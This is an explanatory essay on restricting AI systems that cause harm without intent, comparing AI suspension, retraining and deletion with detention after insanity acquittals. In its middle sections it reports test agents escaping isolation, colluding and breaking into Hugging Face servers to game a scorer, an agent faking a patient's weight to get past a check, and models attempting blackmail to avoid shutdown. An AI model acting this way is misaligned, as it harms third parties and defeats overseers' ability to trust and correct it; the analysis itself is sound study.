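# Restrictions on AI systems that caused harm without intent: the link to the act, time limits and review

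## Harm without intent and the kinds of restriction

A restriction on an AI system limits what the system may do, where it may do it, or for whom. Courts, regulators and the companies that build or use AI systems impose restrictions to prevent further harm, usually because some harm has already happened, often without anyone intending it. They must decide whether to narrow the system's use or switch it off, and for how long, or to withdraw it for good. Courts face a similar problem with people who did harm but are not to blame, such as defendants acquitted because of a mental disorder, and the orders made in those cases offer a comparison. The dispute is over whether a restriction needs a link to the harmful act, a time limit and a regular review.

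Existing rules for AI systems offer little guidance on any of this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may run again.

### An invented hospital case

This case and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals over long periods with minimal human intervention. In one year the agent places 200,000 orders, 20,000 of them for children. Four of the children's orders are for ten times the right dose, and two of the patients suffer injuries. The hospital finds no such error in the 180,000 orders for adults. The error rate is therefore one in 5,000 for children's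 orders and one in 50,000 for all orders. The company behind the agent also sells the same underlying model to write discharge letters at 500 clinics, and no clinic has reported any harm from the letters.

"The AI" in this story could mean the model, a deployed system or an instance. The model is the trained network, defined by its numerical weights, and many products can run on it. A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, in use for some purpose, so the ordering agent and the letter writer are two deployed systems on one model. An instance is a single running copy of a deployed system. The hospital may have dozens of instances running at once with the same weights, and closing the one that wrote a bad order would leave the same faults in the others. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the system. The deployer, here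 the hospital, is the organisation that uses it.

### The harmful act and the guilty mind

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) explains that a criminal conviction normally requires both a harmful act or failure to act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The mental state required depends on the offence. Some offences require knowledge, while others require only negligence, meaning that a reasonable person would have known. Strict liability offences, such as speeding, require no proof of a mental state.

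An AI system can clearly commit the act, as the agent did when it placed the orders, but the difficulty is showing a guilty mind. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law currently treats AI as software or property. It is not a legal person (a human or corporate entity that can hold rights and duties), and it has no mind that could be guilty. A conviction would also have little effect, since, as Nguyen and colleagues note, nobody can imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse.

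Lawyers therefore look for a human behind the act. Kingston summarises three routes to liability that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed. Someone who uses a system to commit an offence is the offender, and the system is an "innocent agent", like a dog that its owner sets on a neighbour. Programmers or users who knew that an offence was a natural and probable consequence of their program may be liable for it. A court might also hold the system itself directly liable, which Kingston thinks may be possible for strict liability offences. The first two routes are hard to use if nobody at the hospital or the provider ordered or expected the overdoses.

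Even when the law finds no guilty mind, an AI system can intend a result in a modest sense, if the result or a step towards it is part of the plan that steers the system's behaviour. This definition leaves open whether the system has experiences. Evidence of the plan comes from the system's written reasoning, if the provider keeps it, and from how the system responds to obstacles. The four overdoses could have left the same entries in the hospital's records whether or not the system intended them in this sense.

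The agent may have misplaced a decimal point while converting a child's weight. Its goal was a correct order, and the harm was no part of that goal. Or the provider may have trained the agent to clear orders quickly, and it learned to skip confirming a child's weight. It still did not aim to give an overdose, but anyone who looked at the shortcut could have foreseen one. Or the pharmacy software may have rejected the order, and the agent entered a false weight to get it through. In that case, it planned the harmful step as a means of doing its job. A nurse who did the same would be in serious trouble, but the agent is not, because the law does not regard it as something that can deserve blame.

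The term "harm without intent" covers all of these versions. It means harm from an AI system's behaviour where neither the system nor any person behind it had a blameworthy purpose to cause it. This includes harm from a system that planned the harmful step but had no blameworthy purpose. A non-culpable agent is anyone or anything that did the harmful act without being open to blame for it.

The versions call for different precautions. A dose check might well catch a misplaced decimal point, but an agent that enters false weights to get past that check may get past the next one too, including one a regulator has just added.

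A story that Kingston takes from Hallevy shows how easily the categories blur. In the story, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory identified a worker as a threat to its mission, calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into a neighbouring machine, and killed him. Kingston places the case under natural and probable consequences, which concerns what the programmers or users might have known, although the robot chose the push as the means to its goal.

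### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented real case of this sort involved no injuries. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

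Fuller reports published on 26 August contradicted Fortune's (2026) earlier interpretation that the AI did not know it was hacking. Early accounts had made the agents sound almost innocent. In July, Fortune reported that OpenAI had found no malicious intent, and that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

One investigation came from two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another against OpenAI's intentions, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that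 they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, instead emphasizes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online, which it describes as a primary driver. The two accounts are closer than they look, since OpenAI also reports that most of the agents already had the right answer and that many kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

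On either account the damage to Hugging Face was a means, or a side effect of one, and no agent seems to have wanted it for its own sake. But the agents did plan the break-in, so the incident belongs with the false weight and is far from the misplaced decimal point. In the written reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while some others called it unethical and declined to take part. A prosecutor would treat such words from a human defendant as proof of knowledge. From an AI system, they are good evidence that the rule figured in its reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the system can be to blame for breaking it.

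There is reason for caution about these findings because Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They worry that the model gave them an overly charitable picture. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations into the "motives" behind an incident and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI's partial explanation is that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

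OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A model can therefore be measurably more dangerous on its own than in a deployed system, and a restriction aimed at one may not cover the other.

### The people behind the system

The people who build or use an AI system can be negligent even if the system had no intent to harm. Kingston explains that a claimant in negligence normally has to show that the defendant had a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. Causation is much easier to prove when a system takes an action than when it only recommends one, because another person decides whether to follow a recommendation. The hospital's agent takes actions. Its provider might have breached a duty by failing to test children's doses, and the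 hospital might have done so by relying on the agent too heavily.

Critics can fault OpenAI's conduct before the break-in on several points. By OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize this was happening. The company had monitoring software that would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but was not running it on these tests.

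California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state alleges more than carelessness, claiming that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

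If the state proves all of it, the company is culpable, but the incident is still harm without intent, because knowing that safeguards are missing is different from wanting a break-in. Harm can also occur without anyone being culpable. Krook uses "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, for harms that no user or developer could have predicted and for which nobody is responsible. If a regulator had to find a negligent person before restricting the hospital's agent, it might never be able to act.

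### What counts as a restriction

Restriction is one of several responses to harm, and a single lawsuit can ask for most of them at once. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists what the state wants from OpenAI. The injunctions, court orders that would govern the company's future conduct, are closest to a restriction. The return of money or property gained through unfair competition is closer to compensation, which makes up for a loss. Civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation work much like a punishment, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on these requests.

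In the hospital case, compensation is money for the two injured patients and punishment is a fine on a negligent provider. Repair is correcting whatever produced the wrong doses. A restriction keeps other children safe in the meantime, and it makes sense even if nobody owes compensation and nobody deserves a fine. Its possible forms, from mildest to harshest, are these:

- Under human checking, a pharmacist approves every children's order before it takes effect, which comes to about 55 orders a day.
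- Under narrower use, the agent stops ordering for children and keeps the 180,000 orders for adults.
- Under suspension, the hospital switches the agent off and staff take over all 200,000 orders, but the weights and stored state survive, so that the agent can resume.
- Under forced retraining, the provider has to change the weights, and the letters at the 500 clinics may change too if they run on the new version.
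- Under deletion, the provider destroys the weights or stored state, and nobody can resume the system.

The ranking is approximate, since a weekend's suspension is less severe than a permanent ban on children's orders. Forced retraining is partly a repair, though an authority compels it.

One kind of restriction can also turn into another. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. The order was formally a case of narrower use, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. This was conditional lifting, in which a restriction ends on a stated proof of safety,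 with no date set. The episode was unusual in involving a stop at all, since Perez found none in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm he analysed.

Unlike milder restrictions, deletion destroys evidence along with the danger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which is a suspension. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model during their inquiry, but later investigators still could. If the weights were deleted, nobody could ever use the model that carried out the attack to test an explanation of it.

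The three conditions can apply to any of these restrictions. The offence link ties the restriction to the harmful act, which may determine what triggers the restriction, what it covers or how long it can last. A time limit sets a date on which the restriction ends. With a cap, it ends then even if risk remains, while with a sunset it ends unless the authority renews it and gives reasons. Review is a new decision, made at set intervals or on request, on whether the grounds for the restriction still hold.

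## Whether a system that is not to blame may be restricted

An offence link, a time limit and a review all limit a power to restrict, so someone first has to show that the power exists when nobody is to blame. The usual argument looks ahead to harm that may still happen:

1. Without a restriction, the system is likely to cause more harm.
2. Preventing harm to other people is a legitimate aim.
3. The restriction would prevent that harm, and nothing milder would.
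4. Therefore an authority may impose the restriction, whether or not anyone is to blame.

Few people would dispute the second premise, but the first is a forecast and needs evidence. If nothing changes at the hospital, the best guess for next year is another four tenfold errors in children's orders, although a count this small is consistent with a long-run average of about one to ten a year. There is much less reason to expect such errors in adults' orders. None occurred in 180,000 orders, so the true rate is probably below one in 60,000.

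Whether the third premise is true depends on who takes over the agent's work. Suppose the agent stops ordering for children, and the doctors who replace it make a tenfold error in one order in 4,000. The hospital should then expect five such errors a year instead of four, so the restriction would leave children slightly less safe.

Whether a restriction works also depends on what went wrong. Requiring a pharmacist to approve doses would do little to prevent harm from a false weight, because the dose would match the weight shown beside it. An authority with no interest in blame therefore still needs to know whether the agent planned the harmful step.

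The argument has a gap, because the mildest measure that works can still do more damage than it prevents. This would happen if the only sure way to avoid one wrong dose a year were to stop treating children. The philosophical model behind the argument closes this gap by adding a condition.

### The quarantine model

The model for restricting a system that is not to blame comes from a debate about people. Free will sceptics hold that nobody is responsible for an action in the sense of basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise simply for having done it. If they are right, nobody deserves prison, and the state needs another justification for locking up a violent offender. The philosopher Derk Pereboom compares such detention to quarantine. People who carry a dangerous disease are often not responsible for having caught it, yet most of us agree that the state may sometimes isolate them.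 Pereboom argues that detaining a dangerous person who is not responsible for his crimes could be just as legitimate. He bases this on the right to defend oneself and others, which permits only the minimum harm needed for adequate protection.

In *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, the philosopher Gregg Caruso places this analogy within public health ethics and sets out what the restrainer owes the person restrained. Whoever wants to limit a person's liberty must always justify doing so. They must use the least restrictive measure that protects the public, and the benefit to society must exceed the burden on the detainee, a condition missing from the argument above. They must also give the detainee adequate care and attempt rehabilitation. The process must be fair, with public reasons, a way to dispute the decision and a body to enforce the rules. Caruso also thinks detention is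 a last resort, since quarantine becomes necessary only when efforts to prevent disease have failed. He wants the state to work first on the causes of crime, such as poverty, addiction and untreated mental illness.

People can apply this argument to AI without being free will sceptics, because it depends only on the particular agent not being to blame. The law already treats AI systems as not to blame. Courts also detain people after insanity acquittals without blaming them, and most judges presumably believe in free will.

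Critics of such models often say that only desert can set an upper limit on how harshly the state treats someone. Caruso answers that danger sets one too, since anything harsher than protection requires is unjustified. This limits severity but doesn't set a date on which the restriction must end. Pereboom accepts that safety may require confining someone indefinitely if rehabilitation fails, as long as his life is no more miserable than necessary. Quarantine also doesn't require a harmful act, since the state may isolate a carrier who has not yet infected anyone. On this model the four overdoses matter only as evidence of danger, so the case for requiring a link to an offence or a time limit has to rest on other reasons.

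Caruso also leaves open how likely or how serious a threat must be, which he thinks is hard to settle in the abstract. For a small threat, such as a driver who ignores a stop sign, he would allow a suitable fine and nothing more punitive. The philosopher Neil Levy pointed out to him that each incident carries little risk, but a habit of ignoring stop signs makes serious harm highly probable, which might justify taking away the licence. This accumulated risk matters even more for software than for drivers. At a rate of one error in 5,000 orders, which may sound tolerable, 100 hospitals of the same size using the agent would together see about 400 tenfold errors a year.

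### The compensation objection

The philosopher Saul Smilansky (2011), in *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, argues that detention without blame would be ruinously expensive. He is arguing against hard determinists, who believe that prior causes determine everything people do and that this rules out responsibility. He grants that they may find it permissible to lock up wrongdoers, but says justice would oblige them to replace punishment with what he calls "funishment".

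Kimberly Ferzan set out the steps of Smilansky's argument in a 2011 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. On the view it targets, offenders do not deserve hardship and society confines them for its own benefit, so it must compensate them, just as it must pay when it takes someone's property. Losing one's liberty is a great loss, so the places of confinement would have to be as secure as prisons but otherwise "resemble five-star hotels". The better they became, the more people would find crime worthwhile. Law-abiding citizens would then face more crime and also pay for the hotels. Smilansky calls this a practical *reductio*, meaning that the view defeats itself once a society tries to live by it.

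A defender of quarantine can reject the comparison with property. Someone who pins down a sleepwalker holding a knife is not taking anything from him for gain. They must use no more force than necessary and help him afterwards, but they do not owe him a luxury holiday. Pereboom puts detention in this category by appealing to self-defence, and Caruso's list of duties goes no further than adequate care.

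Smilansky replies that even a move toward funishment would considerably weaken deterrence. The sleepwalker example answers the objection that prisons would have to become hotels, but it doesn't answer this reply. Replacing harsh prisons with decent ones relies on the loss of liberty alone to deter enough people. An argument about desert can't establish whether it would, because that depends on evidence about crime.

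Neither half of the objection applies to an AI system that has no interests. It has suffered no loss that anyone could compensate, and the prospect of a comfortable suspension will not lead other systems to misbehave. The objection does apply to companies, because the agent is the provider's property and the provider might well demand payment for each week that a regulator keeps it off the market. But a provider that expected such payments would have less reason to test children's doses before selling the product. Smilansky's worry about incentives is therefore a good reason not to compensate companies for restrictions that their own products made necessary.

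### Which duties remain if the system has no interests

Something has interests if things can go well or badly for it. Whether any AI system has interests is an open question, but suppose the hospital's agent has none. Then nobody has a duty of care towards it while it is suspended, because nothing can make it more comfortable. Nobody owes it rehabilitation either, although patients may have a claim to have it repaired if a working agent would serve them better than overstretched staff.

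The duty to use the least restrictive measure still applies, for the sake of other people. Suspending the whole agent would give staff 180,000 adult orders a year to handle with no demonstrated gain in safety, and tired staff make mistakes. Whoever restricts the agent must still justify the measure, but the burden is lighter because no one's liberty is at stake. Fair process is also still required because the provider, the hospital and the patients may each want to see the reasons and dispute them, even though the agent has no complaint to bring. The duty to prevent harm is unchanged, and here it means testing children's doses before the agent places a real order.

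The supposition might be wrong, and nobody can undo a deletion. This is a modest reason to suspend the system rather than delete it whenever both would protect patients equally well.

Courts already act against things that have no interests. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay it. None of this requires the ship to be conscious. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that a court could similarly seize the funds or "arrest" the software of an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner.

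The precedent of ship arrest supports only part of the preventive argument. Courts arrest ships mainly to secure payment, so the practice shows that a court can restrain a thing without finding it guilty, but not how dangerous the thing must be to justify restraint. Arrest also works because the owner wants the ship back. Suspending the hospital's agent could put the same pressure on its provider.

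### Punishing the AI itself

Some legal scholars would go beyond restriction and punish the system. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews this debate, including Gabriel Hallevy's proposal that a court might hold an AI system directly liable. On its account, Hallevy reasons from the treatment of companies. Criminal law already applies to corporations, although they cannot be imprisoned, and courts have adapted the penalties to fit. Hallevy thinks courts could do the same for AI, replacing the death penalty with deletion and community service with work for the public good. He suggests that nothing else is needed once the models of criminal liability apply.

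Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that punishing an AI system would be justified only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They accept that punishment might discourage other developers from building similar products and could express society's condemnation. But they conclude that it is too radical and that its drawbacks are too great, and they would instead make a designated "responsible person" liable for crimes that the system commits.

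Joanna Bryson and her co-authors warn that companies could benefit by assigning responsibility to an AI system whose punishment achieves nothing. Ungless and colleagues say Air Canada attempted this in a dispute over wrong information from its chatbot. The ruling held that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for the content of its website.

Punishment and restriction can both consist of switching a system off, but they differ once somebody repairs the fault. Suppose the provider corrects the weight conversion within ten days and proves that the correction works. A restriction would then no longer be justified, but a six-month punishment would continue for more than five months. No patient would be safer during that time, and if the agent has no interests, it would feel nothing. Deletion would be worse, because it would also end the discharge letters at 500 clinics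 where nothing went wrong. Abbott and Sarch have the stronger argument unless punishment changes how systems behave.

### Whether a sanction could deter a system

Deterrence works through a threat, and for an AI system it needs three premises:

1. The system has goals that guide its choices.
2. The sanction would set those goals back by more than the harmful act would advance them.
3. The system can foresee the sanction when it chooses.

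If all three premises hold, the threat should make the harmful act less likely. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, believe that competent agents will satisfy them, and that the best of today's agents already respond to incentives. They have practical evidence for the first premise. Today's agents can plan an event or finish a long programming task, trying another approach when one fails and making many decisions that no human reviews. None of this requires consciousness. Arbel and colleagues note that even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins.

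Even when a system has goals, a threat may not prevent harm, because the harm may have nothing to do with those goals. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects that incentives address bad motives, while AI agents often do harm through incompetence, for example when a customer service agent meets a question unlike anything in its training data. A threat would not have prevented the misplaced decimal point, because the hospital's agent was already trying to order the right dose. Only the agent that entered a false weight made a choice that a threat might have changed.

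The two sides seem to disagree most about the second premise. Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter them. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Arbel and colleagues can accept this. They think an agent does not need to value money for its own sake, since almost any goal requires money, energy or computing power, and losing them makes the goal harder to reach.

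Arbel and colleagues' answer works only if the agent still has something to do when the sanction takes effect. If the ordering agent aims to complete today's orders, a suspension three months later does not hinder that aim. Most current agents also own nothing a court could take. Arbel and colleagues propose changing this through "A-corps", companies owned by humans and run by AI systems, which could hold property and lose it in court. Their case for deterrence by fines therefore depends heavily on an institution that does not yet exist.

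On the third premise, they say that an agent does not need to be trained on a legal rule if it learns of the sanction while it works. In an online simulation they built, language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. This is useful evidence that models can take a sanction into account, but the simulation gives them the payoffs. A real agent would have to learn that a penalty exists and judge how likely it is that anyone will detect the act and trace it to the right system, which is difficult when many copies share the same weights.

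The Hugging Face incident, which was not a simulation, offers some evidence that expected consequences can affect what AI agents do. Many of the agents kept going because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found their answers. The evidence is limited because they were wrong about the scorer, and because a test score is much closer to what training rewards than a court order is.

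Even where all three premises hold, deterrence can backfire, because an agent that loses something by being switched off has a reason to avoid it. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Kolt warns that deliberately building agents to value their own freedom could encourage this resistance, and that agents with their own financial interests might put those ahead of the user's. A threat of suspension might lead the hospital's agent either to order more carefully or to hide its errors.

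Making suspension easier for a system to accept gives the system less reason to resist, but it also makes suspension a poor deterrent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that they will act to avoid shutdown. That seems sensible for safety, though it weakens the threat of shutdown.

For today's systems, the case for deterrence is therefore plausible in some settings and weak in most. But a restriction does not have to deter a system to prevent harm. The hospital's agent cannot place a wrong order while it is switched off, whatever its goals are and whether or not it expected the suspension.

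### The public wish to punish AI

Many people want to punish AI systems anyway. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon's crowdworking site, Mechanical Turk, and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI program, a robot or a human had done it, and whether that agent was supervised by a human or completely autonomous.

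Participants rated how far the agent was responsible, deserved punishment and was aware of what it did, on a four-point scale starting at zero. Those who read about an AI program or robot also judged what punishing it would achieve, on a five-point scale where negative values mean disagreement. The average answers were as follows:

| Question | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (0 to 3) | 1.48 | 2.34 |
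| Deserved punishment (0 to 3) | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness (0 to 3) | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Punishment would achieve retribution (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | not asked |
| Punishment would deter (−2 to 2) | −0.75 | not asked |
| The agent could reform (−2 to 2) | 0.55 | not asked |

Participants wanted a fair amount of punishment for agents that they considered barely aware, though they doubted that it would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. They also opposed letting AI systems own assets or have physical independence, which the researchers treat as preconditions for civil and criminal liability. Participants who expected punishment to deter tended to want more of it (correlation 0.34). Those who expected it to reform the system did not (−0.02), so participants do not seem to have wanted punishment as a way to correct the system.

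The survey used short written scenarios and is older than the agents now in use, so its exact averages matter less than the pattern. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra that found a similar pattern in how people behaved. When a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money, they gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less. Afterwards they acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

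Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims cannot choose to feel satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. An injured child's parents, for example, may take little comfort from a fine on a company they have never heard of. Ignoring such feelings altogether could also weaken the law's legitimacy.

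But the wish to punish cannot justify a restriction, because it is not evidence that the agent will cause more harm or that a milder measure would fail. If the hospital kept the agent switched off to satisfy the parents, the suspension would be a punishment, and its length would depend on their anger rather than on the danger.

The hospital can respond better to the parents by explaining what happened and publishing its reasons for the restriction, and the parents can ask who should have tested the agent. Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey would probably approve of that question, since they judged the people and companies around the AI, as well as the AI itself, responsible and deserving of punishment. Publicly switching off the agent might satisfy some of the anger, but it could also draw attention away from the provider.

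## Criminal law: people acquitted because of mental disorder

Courts that acquit a defendant because of a mental disorder have had to decide whether the defendant's act matters only as evidence of danger, as it does in the quarantine model. Detention through the criminal courts normally starts with a harmful act, while civil commitment requires no crime. Legal systems disagree about whether that harmful act should also limit how long the detention lasts.

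### A stolen jacket and an indefinite stay

In September 1975 police in Washington, D.C., arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store. The offence, attempted petit larceny, carried a maximum of one year in prison. A hospital psychologist reported that Jones had paranoid schizophrenia and that the attempted theft resulted from it. He pleaded not guilty by reason of insanity, and the prosecution did not contest the plea. In March 1976 the court sent him to St Elizabeths, a public mental hospital.

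Local law gave Jones a hearing within 50 days, and after that he could ask for one every six months. To be released, he had to show it was more likely than not that he had recovered or was no longer dangerous. In February 1977, after more than a year in hospital, he argued that the government should either release him or start again under the civil procedure, but the trial court refused. Under the civil procedure, he could have had a jury, and the government would have had to prove that he was ill and dangerous by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard.

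In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against Jones, who had been acquitted of theft by reason of insanity. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, said the verdict established that Jones had committed a criminal act because of mental illness. Powell thought Congress could reasonably infer from this that Jones was still ill and dangerous, even though the crime was not violent.

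But Powell did not let the theft determine how long Jones could be detained, and called the sentence Jones might have received "irrelevant". A prison sentence reflects retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation, but the state may not punish someone it has acquitted. It detains him to treat him and to protect the public, and nobody can predict how long he will take to recover. A shoplifter who remained ill and dangerous could therefore be held for years, even though someone who had done something terrible could leave within 50 days if he had recovered.

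Powell also saw practical problems with using the sentence as a cap. Jones had not explained whether the limit should be the maximum or the minimum sentence, how it should allow for parole, or what to do with people whose acts could have brought life imprisonment or death. By Powell's count, only Connecticut had enacted the rule Jones wanted.

### The dissenters' alternative

The four dissenters proposed a time limit closer to a sunset than to a cap. To keep Jones in hospital after a year, the government would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that he still needed to be there. Justice William Brennan, joined by two colleagues, expected that Jones would probably be recommitted if the government could meet this burden. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote separately, would have presumed that Jones had a right to freedom once the year was over.

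Brennan mainly argued that an insanity verdict concerns one moment in the past, while detention requires a judgment about the present and the future. He cited research in which even the best attempts to identify dangerous people were wrong about two-thirds of the time, almost always because they predicted danger that never appeared. Hardly anyone had studied whether a non-violent offence such as shoplifting predicted anything. The longer a person goes without repeating the act, the less likely they are to repeat it.

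The US Supreme Court majority replied that mistakes were less of a concern in these cases. Civil commitment might confine someone who was merely eccentric, but Jones had raised the insanity defence himself, and a crime is more than eccentric behaviour. This is a fair answer to the worry about eccentrics, but it does not show that a man who once tried to steal a jacket will be dangerous years later.

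Brennan's figures come from research of the 1970s and early 1980s, and prediction has since become more systematic. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples containing 24,827 people. Of the people whom violence prediction tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, so a court that detained all of them would still be wrong more often than right. The tools were much better at identifying people who would not be violent, since 91% of those rated as low risk were not.

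The burden of proof matters more when predictions are this poor, and Brennan thought the hospital had made Jones's burden harder to meet. At his first hearing, staff cited his limited participation in ward activities as a sign that he had not recovered. He was then taking about 900 milligrams of the antipsychotic Thorazine a day, more than twice his dose when the hospital declared him fit for trial. The hospital's psychologist called this a heavy dose.

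The right to a hearing every six months was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1983 the US Supreme Court noted that the record contained no request from Jones for a release hearing since 1977.

### When the reason for detention ends

Powell relied on *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), a case about a defendant who had not been tried. Theon Jackson, who was deaf and could not speak, faced two robbery charges. Indiana committed him until he became fit to stand trial, although the doctors who examined him doubted that he ever would. The US Supreme Court held that the nature and length of a commitment must "bear some reasonable relation" to its purpose. Indiana could hold Jackson only for the time reasonably needed to find out whether he was likely to become fit. If he was not, it had to use ordinary civil commitment or release him.

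Jackson had already been confined for three and a half years, but the justices declined to set a specific time limit for other cases because facilities and procedures varied from state to state. Many states used this freedom to allow long commitments. According to *Forty Years After Jackson v. Indiana*, in 2007 30% of states still allowed felony defendants to be committed indefinitely to restore their fitness. About 40% of the others allowed between one and ten years, or tied the period to the possible sentence, which could mean life. Requiring detention to be reasonable in length seems to have little effect without a defined limit.

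The same principle can also require release while a person is still dangerous. A Louisiana court had acquitted Terry Foucha of burglary and of firing a gun, and in 1988 the staff of his psychiatric hospital recommended his release. A doctor testified that Foucha had recovered from a drug-induced psychosis but still had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease and thought untreatable. Foucha had also been in several fights, and the doctor would not certify that he was safe. Louisiana sent him back to the hospital because he had not proved that he was no longer dangerous.

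In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It held that a state may confine an acquitted person only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Because Foucha had recovered from his illness, the state could no longer hold him, even if his personality was worrying. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the deciding vote, stressed that the ruling concerned Louisiana's particular scheme.

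Under *Foucha*, detention may last only as long as the grounds for it do. The limit doesn't depend on the seriousness of the act or a fixed date. On similar reasoning, if the provider had repaired the hospital's ordering agent but a regulator suspected a different fault, the regulator would need evidence of that fault and a separate decision to keep the agent suspended.

### Spain, Italy and Oregon: limits based on the penalty

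Spain gives the act a much larger role. Its courts can impose preventive orders, called security measures, on people who are not to blame. Under the Criminal Code (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1995, as amended), a court must first find that the person committed an act the law defines as a crime, and that the act and the person's circumstances make further crimes probable.

Article 6.2 sets two limits. A measure may not be harsher or longer than the penalty that could apply to the act, and it may not go beyond what is necessary to prevent the danger. A confined person is released when he reaches either limit. If his act could not have led to prison, the court cannot confine him and must choose a milder measure, such as supervision in the community or a driving ban. A Spanish court could not have sent Jones to a hospital for his theft if it had carried only a fine.

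A Spanish court that orders detention must state the maximum length in its judgment. At least once a year, a supervising judge proposes continuing, ending, replacing or suspending the measure. The court that imposed it then hears the person and gives a reasoned decision. Shortly before the maximum expires, the court must alert the prosecutor, who can consider whether civil measures are necessary. Detention under criminal law ends at the maximum, but the person might still not be released.

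A 2013 government bill would have weakened the cap by allowing courts to extend psychiatric detention indefinitely, but parliament left that change out of the reform it passed in 2015. Article 6.2 was still in force in its original form in April 2025.

Italy adopted its cap much later, while it was closing its judicial psychiatric hospitals. Some people had stayed in them for decades after minor offences because judges kept renewing their detention. Italians called this an *ergastolo bianco*, or "white life sentence". Law 81/2014, which confirmed an emergency decree of the same year, limits detention to the maximum prison term for the offence. The limit is high, since few convicted offenders receive the maximum, and it does not apply to offences that carry a life sentence.

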